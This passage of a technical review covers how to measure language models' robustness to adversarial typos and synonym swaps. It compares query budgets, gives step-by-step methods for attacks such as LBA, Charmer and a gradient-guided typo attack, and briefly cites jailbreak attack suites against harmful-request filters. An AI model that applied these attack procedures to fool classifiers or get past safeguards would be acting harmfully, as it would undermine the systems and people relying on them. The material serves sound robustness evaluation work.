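Many services return only the model's answer and not its probability, so a greedy search can't rank failed misspellings by how close they came to working. If the model's answers vary, an evaluator can estimate the probability by asking the same question repeatedly. But distinguishing a 95 per cent chance of the right answer from a 90 per cent chance takes around 200 calls for each version of the text, and a greedy search has to make that comparison for thousands of candidates.

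The evaluator also has to extract an answer from the model's output. Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for multiple-choice answers in a strict format. The model often didn't follow it, and they had to extract some answers by hand. That isn't practical in a search with thousands of queries, but a program that marks every badly formatted answer as wrong would count some correct answers as failures.

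### Answers that change between runs

A language model can give different answers to identical text. Ioannou and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Flash 25 times on the same 200 sentence pairs in each of several languages. After they replaced some of the words, the model gave its most common answer to a Thai pair in only 67 per cent of runs on average.

Random wrong answers matter much more for a search than for a single test. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer on 1 per cent of calls, regardless of spelling. An attack that makes 133 queries per text would get at least one wrong answer on 74 per cent of texts, and one that makes 8,000 would get one on practically every text. The model would appear to have almost no robustness, even though misspellings had no effect on it. An incomplete search has the opposite effect, making a model look more robust than it is, but the two errors don't reliably cancel.

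The remedy is to repeat the query whenever a misspelling seems to work. The 8,000-query search would produce about 80 false alarms. Repeating each of those queries five times, and counting a misspelling only if at least three of the repeats are wrong, would take about 400 extra queries and leave less than a 0.1 per cent chance of a false failure on that text. The original text needs repeats too, because if the model often gets it wrong, the misspelling may not be what caused the error. Setting the model to choose its most likely token each time also helps, but may not remove all the variation in a hosted service.

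### An attack that sees only answers

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, designed an attack for services that return only a label and for budgets of 50 to 1,000 queries per text. It replaces words with synonyms and doesn't misspell them. Its method is still relevant, because it avoids the need for probabilities by starting with a text that already fools the model and then making the alterations smaller:

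1. Replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the model's label changes. Then put back as many of the original words as possible without losing the wrong label.
2. Pick one of the words that are still altered and propose a different synonym for it.
3. Score the proposal without querying the model. The score is higher if the text stays close to the original and reads fluently, and if altering that position has often gone with a wrong label in earlier queries.
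4. Accept or reject the proposal at random, with better scores more likely to pass. Query the model only if the proposal passes.
5. If the label is still wrong, keep the new text and try to restore more of the original words. Repeat until the budget runs out.

The random acceptance step comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard way to sample from a distribution too large to list. This step lets the attack return to a word it has already altered, which an ordinary greedy search doesn't do.

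The table compares success rates against BERT at the smallest and largest budgets. TextFooler, like TextBugger, has access to the model's probabilities and ranks the words before altering them.

| Texts | Queries allowed | Answer-only attacks | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 50 / 150 | 90.7 / 94.6% | 32.6 / 63.3% | 13.7 / 73.2% |
| AG News | 100 / 300 | 78.0 / 87.7% | 23.9 / 56.8% | 16.1 / 55.9% |
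| Yelp | 200 / 600 | 97.1 / 99.6% | 38.4 / 76.4% | 32.2 / 80.1% |
| IMDb | 400 / 1,000 | 87.3 / 93.3% | 44.8 / 76.1% | 40.3 / 75.0% |

The column for answer-only attacks covers LBA and four rivals. All five have the same success rate because they share the first step, which determines whether the attack succeeds. LBA improves on the others by altering less of the text. With 400 queries per IMDb review, it altered 4.2 per cent of the words, while the best rival altered 14.1 per cent.

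The answer-only attacks succeed more often than TextBugger and TextFooler, even though they have less information. TextBugger and TextFooler use many of their queries to rank words and then alter one word at a time, while the answer-only attacks begin by replacing words freely. The attacks therefore differ in their search methods and their limits on alterations, not only in the information they have.

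Guo and colleagues also attacked three language models with the smallest budgets. On the short film reviews, the answer-only attacks succeeded on 89.6 per cent of texts against Llama 2, 96.6 per cent against Vicuna and 71.7 per cent against a model listed as GPT-4o, although its version name is for a "mini" model. On Yelp reviews, the rates were 63.1, 74.7 and 50.7 per cent, respectively.

Many of these successes may be invalid because the synonyms changed the meaning. When ten volunteers read 50 short reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT, they gave the original label only 70.4 per cent of the time. For IMDb reviews, the figure was 90.6 per cent.

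Misspellings should preserve the meaning better, and the same procedure could use them. An evaluator would misspell words at random until the answer became wrong, then correct them one by one as long as the answer stayed wrong. The score would need to change, because LBA penalises grammatical errors and unusual wording, and most misspellings would count as both. The number of misspelt words would be a natural substitute. This approach is less suitable for a test that allows only one edit, because the attack may never reduce a heavily misspelt text to a single typo that makes the answer wrong.

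### Charmer on Llama 2 and Vicuna

In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer, their greedy character-level attack, on Llama 2-Chat 7B. They put each text into a prompt and read the model's next-token probabilities for the possible labels, so the attack wouldn't work on a service that returns only text. To save computation, they used Charmer-Fast and added a step that masks each token in turn to find the most influential ones, then limits the search to those.

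| Task | DeepWordBug, Llama 2 | TextBugger, Llama 2 | Charmer-Fast, Llama 2 | Charmer-Fast, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50.8% | 41.9% | 95.5% | 100% |
| QNLI | 49.9% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 94.7% |
| RTE | 51.0% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 89.6% |

Llama 2 is about sixty times the size of BERT but was hardly more robust. Charmer-Fast needed slightly more edits to fool it, with an average edit distance of 2.55 on SST-2, compared with 1.74 for BERT. The paper claims a success rate above 95 per cent on both Vicuna 7B and Llama 2, though the QNLI figure for Llama 2 is slightly lower.

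Tests with DeepWordBug alone would have suggested that about half of Llama 2's correct answers survive misspelling, but no more than 7 per cent survived Charmer-Fast. Charmer's looser rules account for some of that gap, as they did with BERT.

### Random and searched typos on the same model

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, provide a more direct measure of what random typos miss. They tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. For each edit, their Adversarial Typo Attack (ATA) goes through these steps:

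1. Use the model's gradients to find the most influential words in the question.
2. Make a batch of candidates, each with one random typo in one of those words. The typo can be a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter or an extra space.
3. Measure how likely each candidate makes the reply "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question."
4. Keep the candidate with the highest likelihood and start again from there.

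The third step saves a lot of computation because the model can score a fixed sentence in one pass, while a full solution may run to hundreds of tokens. But the attack can discard some of the most damaging typos, since a typo that leads the model to a confident wrong answer may not make it more likely to give up.

The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). ATA made four edits per question.

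| Model | No typos | Random typos | Searched typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 47.5% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-7B | 45.3% | 45.0% | 37.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.8% | 49.2% | 40.1% |

The published table gives Gemma's loss under ATA as 6.3 points, but the averages in the same table differ by 8.3 points. By those averages, random typos caused about a fifth as much loss as ATA on Mistral and less than a tenth as much on the other two models.

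On GSM8K, one typo chosen by search lowered Mistral's accuracy from 43.7 to 38.6 per cent, slightly below the 39.2 per cent it scored with the random typos. Eight typos chosen by search lowered it to 19.2 per cent.

DeepWordBug lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points in the same comparison, but it misspelt the instructions rather than the question. A model can often perform the task despite misspelt instructions, so this result doesn't show that the model is robust to typos in the question.

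ATA needs gradients, so Gan and colleagues tested larger and closed models on questions that they had misspelt to fool Mistral. The Vicuna figures above come from these transferred typos, which still did far more damage than random ones. With eight edits per question, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72 to 58 per cent, a loss of 19 per cent of its correct answers, compared with 56 per cent for Mistral. GPT-3.5 may be more robust, or the typos may be less effective on it because they were chosen to fool Mistral. Only a search for typos that fool GPT-3.5 itself could distinguish these explanations.

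### What tests of newer models measure

No one appears to have published a test that searches for adversarial misspellings against a leading model released in 2026. Most published tests of recent models add random typos to the input, so they measure average performance on noisy text.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included GPT-5.4 among the models they tested in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. They altered one random character in 10 per cent of the words and averaged accuracy over GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense.

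| Model | No typos | Keyboard slips | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

Typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy more when it reasoned before answering, so an evaluator can't assume that reasoning protects a model from them. Spell-checking the prompt didn't reliably restore accuracy in these experiments. Adding fillers such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models, which suggests that the accuracy loss comes from misspelled words rather than longer prompts.

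Some of the altered questions may have had different correct answers. Zhu and colleagues found that numbers accounted for most of the failures on GSM8K. If the edits could change digits, a swap could turn 36 into 63, and a model that solved the new problem correctly would be marked wrong.

The results also vary a lot for the same model and typo rate. Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points on GSM8K when letters were swapped in the main test, but only about one point in a separate test on 500 problems. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the two tests probably differed in which words or characters they altered.

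A comparison with the 2024 results shows how much such details matter. Changing 10 per cent of the words in a GSM8K problem introduces about four or five typos. Random swaps at that rate lowered the score of a slightly newer version of Mistral-7B by 19.6 points, while four searched typos had lowered the older version's score by 16.6. The two tests allowed different edits, and the search couldn't swap letters, so the larger drop doesn't show that random typos are more effective than searched ones.

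*Brittlebench* (2026) tested models on six sets of multiple-choice questions with several kinds of word-level change, including typos and spacing errors. For each model, it reports the largest drop in score caused by any one kind of change. The drop was 6.49 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest drops. This measure is a little closer to a worst case than an average over all the changes would be, but the worst kind is chosen for the whole test rather than for each question. If typos cause new errors on 6 per cent of the questions and spacing errors cause new errors on a different 6 per cent, the reported drop is 6 per cent, although 12 per cent of the questions fail under one or the other.

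In the legal-reasoning evaluation, Ioannou and colleagues inserted random characters into law exam questions and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed at 74 per cent in English and fell from 51 to about 47 per cent in German. With 500 questions per language, the German drop is a net loss of about 20 answers and could be partly chance. On open questions, which another model marked from 1 to 5, the average mark fell by 0.12 in English and 0.43 in German. These results suggest that Gemini can usually read noisy English exam questions, though they don't measure its worst-case performance.

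Tests of smaller open models show that high accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 digital-assistant requests. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, at 71.8 per cent, but under random typos it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 1.3 points. The other competitive models lost between 6.9 and 26 points. The typos were drawn at random only once, so small differences between models may not hold in another draw. In *LANTERN* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini had the largest loss on MMLU, at 10.6 per cent, and accuracy fell further as the typo rate rose.

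Many evaluators generate their typos with a ready-made library. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) used nlpaug, the same library as the legal evaluation, to alter students' answers before a language model graded them. Typos made the grades less accurate, though replacing words with synonyms reduced accuracy more.

Researchers are also extending these tests beyond English, as in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025). In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) tested five BERT-type classifiers on Arabic tweets, so their results provide little evidence about large language models. They call their character-level attacks adversarial, but they chose the edits without regard to which characters matter to the model. Inserting diacritics, the marks that show vowels in Arabic,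 lowered the accuracy of some models by 92 per cent. The original tweets contained no diacritics, so the training data for this task had none, and removing them before classification would undo the attack. Diacritics can also change the meaning of an Arabic word, so some of the altered tweets may not be valid tests.

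## Spending a fixed evaluation budget

An evaluator with a fixed number of queries has to choose between testing more texts and searching each text more thoroughly. Testing more texts reduces sampling error, while a more thorough search finds more of the failures. The margin of error that papers usually report covers only sampling error, not the failures that the search missed.

### How cost decides what gets tested

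Jezabek and Singh compared defences across ten systems: BERT and RoBERTa, each undefended and with each of four defences. They attacked each system on five datasets with two sets of permitted edits, using 500 texts per test, for a total of 50,000 attacks. They limited each test to 500 texts because a single attack can take hundreds of model calls.

The table compares what all these attacks require at 40 queries per text, WordScoreAttack's limit, and at 1,574, the exhaustive attack's average on IMDb. The last two rows assume a service that allows 1,000 calls a minute and charges $0.00045 per call, the price used in the earlier example for a short review.

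| | WordScoreAttack | Exhaustive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | at most 2 million | about 79 million |
| Time at the speed of the published tests | 25 hours | 41 days |
| Time at 1,000 calls a minute | 33 hours | 55 days |
| Price | $900 | $35,400 |

The exhaustive figures are too high for the attack as run, because some of the other datasets have much shorter texts than IMDb. But the library version of the attack leaves out most insertions, and a complete search would take about five times as many queries. The 41-day estimate is especially rough because it assumes that the 25 hours Jezabek and Singh report went entirely on these 2 million queries, and because an exhaustive search could save time by testing many candidates in one batch.

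Even so, the difference explains why they ran the exhaustive attack on only one of the 50 combinations of system and dataset. They also designed WordScoreAttack with rate limits in mind, since an attacker or evaluator who uses someone else's model can't get around those limits with a faster computer.

Developers often need to repeat a test. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different stages of training, and attacks each one on 500 texts. WordScoreAttack needs at most 400,000 queries for this, and the exhaustive attack needs about 15.7 million. At the same speed as before, WordScoreAttack takes five hours and the exhaustive attack takes eight days, so only WordScoreAttack is practical to run after every change to the model.

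### Running attacks during training

Adversarial training takes even more queries, because the developer attacks thousands of training texts and repeats this as the model changes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed an attack called A2T for such training. A2T replaces words with synonyms rather than misspelling them, but the need to limit queries is the same.

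A2T needs less computation than TextFooler, an earlier synonym attack, for two reasons. It ranks all the words by the size of their gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass, instead of deleting each word in turn and querying the model. It also uses a smaller model to check that the altered text keeps its meaning. Attacking 1,000 IMDb reviews took 17,268 seconds with TextFooler, 8,760 with TextFooler and gradient ranking, and 5,988 with A2T, so the ranking accounts for about three quarters of the saving.

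A2T is almost three times faster than TextFooler per review attacked, but only about 1.5 times faster per training example, because Yoo and Qi train only on successful attacks and A2T succeeds less often. It succeeded on 42.9 per cent of reviews, compared with 85.0 per cent for TextFooler. Dividing each method's attack time by its number of successes gives about 14 seconds per training example for A2T and 20 for TextFooler.

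Yoo and Qi also reduced the number of examples they generated before each adversarial pass through the training data, to 20 per cent of the dataset's size. For their 20,000 IMDb reviews, that is 4,000 examples, or about 15 hours of attacks on the first pass at the speed above. Generating more didn't reliably help, and 20 per cent produced a more robust model than the larger shares they tried.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent against BERT, before and after training on A2T's examples.

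| Texts | A2T | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 |
| Short film reviews | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 |
| Yelp | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 |

A developer who tested the trained model only with A2T would conclude that training had removed most of the IMDb failures, but TextFooler still succeeded on two thirds of the reviews. On the other two datasets, training barely changed TextFooler's success rate. The two attacks apply different checks on meaning, so some of the gap comes from which replacements they allow, not how they search for them.

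An attack that uses little compute is still a sensible choice for producing training examples, because it can be useful without finding every failure. But the developer should use a more thorough attack to measure the trained model.

### Sampling error and search error

A test on 500 texts gives a slightly different score from a test on another 500. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen texts survives, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

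$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The exhaustive run's accuracy of 66.8 per cent on 500 reviews has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many reviews.

At 1,574 queries per review, that run took about 787,000 queries. WordScoreAttack's forgetful mode, which makes one edit at a time, used 133 queries per review, so it could test about 5,900 reviews with the same number of queries. The IMDb test set has enough reviews for this (25,000), and the larger sample would reduce the margin of error to 1.1 points.

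However, the forgetful mode would miss the same kinds of failures in 5,900 reviews as in 500. If accuracy under this mode stayed at 72.6 per cent, the evaluator would report a range of 71.5 to 73.7 per cent, which excludes the exhaustive run's 66.8 per cent. The larger sample would measure accuracy under that attack more precisely but would hardly improve the estimate of robust accuracy. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models that give a fixed set of answers. As the number of tests grows, one minus the attack success rate converges to an upper bound on the thesis's measure of robustness.

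With a small budget, testing more texts can still be the better choice. Suppose the forgetful mode overstates robust accuracy by six points, roughly the gap between the two runs, and treat the exhaustive run as exact. The typical size of the total error is

$$\sqrt{(\text{search error})^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives this error in percentage points for three budgets.

| Total queries | Forgetful mode | Exhaustive attack |
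|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 7.0 (150 reviews) | 13.1 (13 reviews) |
| 90,000 | 6.2 (677 reviews) | 6.2 (57 reviews) |
| 787,000 | 6.0 (5,917 reviews) | 2.1 (500 reviews) |

Below about 90,000 queries, the forgetful mode gives the more accurate estimate, because the exhaustive attack covers too few reviews. Above that, the exhaustive attack is more accurate, and further queries barely improve the forgetful mode's estimate. However, an evaluator who has run only the forgetful mode doesn't know how large that mode's search error is.

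A more effective test can also provide more evidence than a larger one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives an invented example in which a strong test for harmful behaviour makes an unsafe model misbehave 90 per cent of the time and a safe one 10 per cent of the time. In a weak test, each prompt makes the unsafe model misbehave once in 1,000 tries and the safe one half as often. Passing the strong test once is as much evidence of safety as giving 4,400 harmless answers to the weak one.

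### Checking a sample of the survivors

An evaluator can measure the search error without searching every text exhaustively. The two-stage design and figures below are illustrative and don't come from a paper, although statisticians have long used similar methods in surveys.

1. Run the low-query attack on every text. Count a text as a failure if the model gets it wrong before or during the attack.
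2. Draw a random sample of the survivors and run the exhaustive search on each.
3. Multiply the accuracy under the low-query attack by the share of sampled survivors that hold.

Suppose the forgetful mode leaves 363 of 500 reviews correctly classified, or 72.6 per cent. The evaluator searches 50 of those 363 exhaustively and finds that 46 are still correctly classified, or 92 per cent. The estimated robust accuracy is 0.726 × 0.92, or 66.8 per cent.

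Both stages contribute to the margin of error. If *s* is the share of *n* texts that survive the first stage and *h* is the share of *m* sampled survivors that hold, the margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{h^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+s^2\,\frac{h(1-h)}{m}}$$

Here it is 6.5 points. The first stage takes 66,500 queries and the second takes 78,700 at the exhaustive attack's average, for a total of 145,200.

| Design | Queries | Estimate | Margin of error |
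|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful mode on 500 reviews | 66,500 | 72.6% | 3.9 points, plus the search error |
| Exhaustive search on 92 reviews | 145,000 | 66.8% | 9.6 points |
| Two stages, 500 reviews and 50 survivors | 145,200 | 66.8% | 6.5 points |
| Exhaustive search on 500 reviews | 787,000 | 66.8% | 4.1 points |

The two-stage design is more precise than an exhaustive search with the same number of queries, because the first stage finds most of the failures with few queries. With 787,000 queries, an evaluator could test about 2,230 reviews in the first stage and 310 survivors in the second, for a margin of 2.8 points. An exhaustive search with the same number of queries would cover 500 reviews, for a margin of 4.1 points.

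Texts that survive the attack take more queries than the average text if the search stops at its first success. In the published run, about a quarter of the attacks succeeded. Even if those had taken no queries, the survivors would have averaged only about 2,100 each, which would raise the two-stage total to about 172,000. The library's version of the attack doesn't stop early, so it would not add these extra queries.

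By the earlier estimate, a search that includes every insertion would take around 8,000 queries per review. The second stage would then need 400,000 queries, compared with 4 million for a complete search of all 500 reviews.

Both attacks must use the same perturbation set. If the first attack could also split words with spaces, some failures would come from edits the second attack doesn't allow, and the estimate would be too low. The published versions of WordScoreAttack and the exhaustive attack allow different edits, so an evaluator would have to match their rules before combining them. The figures above don't account for this difference.

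The sample of survivors also has to be random. Checking only the reviews on which the first attack came closest to success would find more failures per query, but applying their failure rate to all the survivors would make the model look less robust than it is.

Even if none of the 50 sampled survivors breaks, the first attack may have missed some failures. If 5.8 per cent of all survivors could be broken, a sample of 50 would still contain none of them one time in twenty. Robust accuracy could then be about four points below the first-stage score. Kaur calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent with the same confidence takes 299 tests without a failure.

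When the rules allow several edits, an exhaustive second stage is usually impossible, but the evaluator can use a stronger search instead, such as Charmer or a wide beam. Apart from sampling error, this gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the first attack. It doesn't estimate robust accuracy itself, because the stronger search also misses failures.

### Dividing the queries among several attacks

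Evaluators can also find more failures by running several low-query attacks and counting a text as a failure if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack finds 60 per cent of the vulnerable texts and another finds 50 per cent. Together they find at least 60 per cent, and 80 per cent if their successes are independent. If both miss the same difficult texts, the second adds little.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses a greedy method to select a combination of attacks from a pool, aiming to come as close as possible to the worst result the whole pool can produce within a limited number of queries. Those attacks search for the smallest numerical change to an input that makes the model fail, so the selected combinations don't apply to misspellings. But an evaluator could use the same method on a small set of texts, repeatedly adding the misspelling attack that makes the model fail on the most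 remaining texts per query, and then run the chosen combination on the full test.

The simplest way to do this is to run a random attack again with a different seed (the number that determines its random choices). In the earlier example of a single vulnerable word with a 5 per cent chance per try, five runs of four tries would raise the chance of finding the failure from 19 to 64 per cent. The evaluator should count a review as a failure if any run breaks it, because an average of the five scores would not reflect the extra failures found.

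### Whether a low-cost test can rank models

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know which model is more robust. A test that uses little compute would be enough if it ranked the models correctly, even if its scores greatly overstated their robustness.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on harmful requests. The study compared 33 language models on 300 prompts, first by asking directly for the harmful content and then with a full suite of attacks. On a fast graphics processor, the suite took an average of 1,731 seconds per prompt, while direct prompting took about one second. For all 33 models, that comes to about 4,760 hours of computation for the suite and less than three for direct prompting.

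Across model families, the rank correlation between the results of plain prompting and those of the full suite was 0.94, where 1 means that both tests put the models in exactly the same order. However, plain prompting generally produced harmful answers less than 5 per cent of the time, except from models that the full suite succeeded against on nearly every prompt. An evaluator could therefore use plain prompting to choose between two models but not to estimate how often either would fail under attack.

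Plain prompting also needed at least 50 prompts to rank models better than the alternatives did. A small test may find no failures in a robust model. If a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests, a test of 50 prompts will find no failures about 36 per cent of the time, so two models with different failure rates can easily tie at zero.

These results concern harmful requests, not misspellings. The models were small, and Beyer and colleagues had trained several of them from the same version of Llama. The researchers call for further tests on other attacks and model sizes, but no one appears to have published a direct replication.

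Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give reason for caution about relying on short attacks. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, they attacked 42 image models by adjusting each picture in small steps along the gradient. Running 10 steps on all the models took 2.15 hours of computation, and running 200 steps took 41.03 hours. One model's accuracy was 60.1 per cent after the shorter attack but only 8.4 per cent after the longer one, while another model's accuracy fell by only 2 percentage points.

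Huang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (−0.006) between models' scores after ten steps and how much accuracy they lost between ten steps and 200. This doesn't directly contradict Beyer and colleagues, who compared the weak test's scores with the strong test's scores rather than with the drop between them. A weak test can rank most models roughly correctly and still fail to identify the few whose accuracy falls sharply under the strong test.

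The result weakens a common defence of shortened tests, because the same shortened test can overstate one model's robustness much more than another's. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses 40 attack steps instead of 100 because computing resources were limited. It acknowledges that some borderline images escape the shorter attack, but argues that comparisons between models are unaffected because every model was tested the same way. Cutting 100 steps to 40 may well do less harm than cutting 200 to ten.

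Huang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the data from the short attack. Their measure, drift, is how much further the ten-step attack lowered a model's margin than a single step did, relative to the drop that a straight-line estimate predicted. Drift had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later loss of accuracy. Seventeen of the 42 models lost at least 20 points. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 models, choosing those with the most drift would find 11 of these 17. Choosing by the ten-step score would find five, and choosing at random would find between four and five on average.

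If each model takes about the same time, running the short attack on all 42 models and the long one on 11 would take about 13 hours instead of 41. Someone testing misspellings could do something similar by recording how much each model's confidence falls after one try per word and after four. A model whose confidence keeps falling would be a good candidate for a longer search. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for text.

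Direct evidence on ranking models by misspellings is limited and mixed. Gan and colleagues found the same ranking of three language models under random typos as under searched ones, but this is weak evidence because there were only three models and their scores were similar. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with exact counts, the less robust of two defended models scored better under HotFlip all three times on SST-2. An evaluator choosing between defences should therefore check the leading ones with a stronger search.

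### What to report

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that don't measure the same thing. Misspelling tests have this problem whenever the rules or budgets differ. The table lists what an evaluator should state, with an invented example based on the forgetful mode.

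| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Perturbation set | One insertion, deletion or swap of inner letters per text; no space edits |
| Query budget | 40 words with four tries each, or 160 queries per text |
| Queries used | 133 per text on average, including texts that survived |
| Number of texts | 500, chosen at random; margin of 3.9 points |
| Random seeds | Five runs, with each score and the score after combining their failures |
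| Stronger check | Exhaustive search on 50 of the survivors; 46 held |

An evaluation report needs to describe the perturbation set in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it, including how it handles short words, stopwords, capital letters and punctuation. Naming a library recipe isn't enough, because the code may leave out edits that the original paper includes.

It is useful to report both the query budget and the number of queries used, because an attack that succeeds early may use far fewer than its limit. An average over only successful attacks leaves out the texts that usually take the most queries. It is also useful to report accuracy at several budgets. If accuracy is still falling at the largest budget, the search probably missed some failures. If it has levelled off, the search may have found all the failures it can, though the rules may allow others.

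Attacks that make the same number of queries can differ greatly in computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks on language models in arithmetic operations rather than queries. The study used harmful requests and limited each attack to ten steps. Against one model with 7 billion parameters, an attack that used ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion operations per prompt to reach a 50 per cent success rate. A gradient-based attack needed about 400 trillion, partly because it tests 128 candidates at every step. By the same method of counting, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so HotFlip's one forward and one backward pass together take about as much as three ordinary queries.

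Counting arithmetic operations can't fully replace counting queries. A larger model uses more operations per answer, so it can appear harder to attack even if the attacker needs no more attempts. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting both counts, along with the number of tokens if the model writes out its reasoning, but those who use a paid service usually can't find out how many operations a query takes.

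An attack that chooses its misspellings at random can give different results with different seeds. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran each of their tests with ten seeds and reported 95 per cent intervals. Even when every seed is fixed, results can vary slightly with the hardware and the batch size, according to the description of *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a library of attacks on language models. A report should therefore state the hardware and batch size along with the seeds.

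Papers omit the stronger check more often than any other item in the table, and it is the only one that measures the search error. Running it on fifty survivors is enough to reveal a large error but not to rule out a small one. If even fifty would take too many queries, the evaluator should report the score as accuracy under a named attack and say that robust accuracy may be lower.
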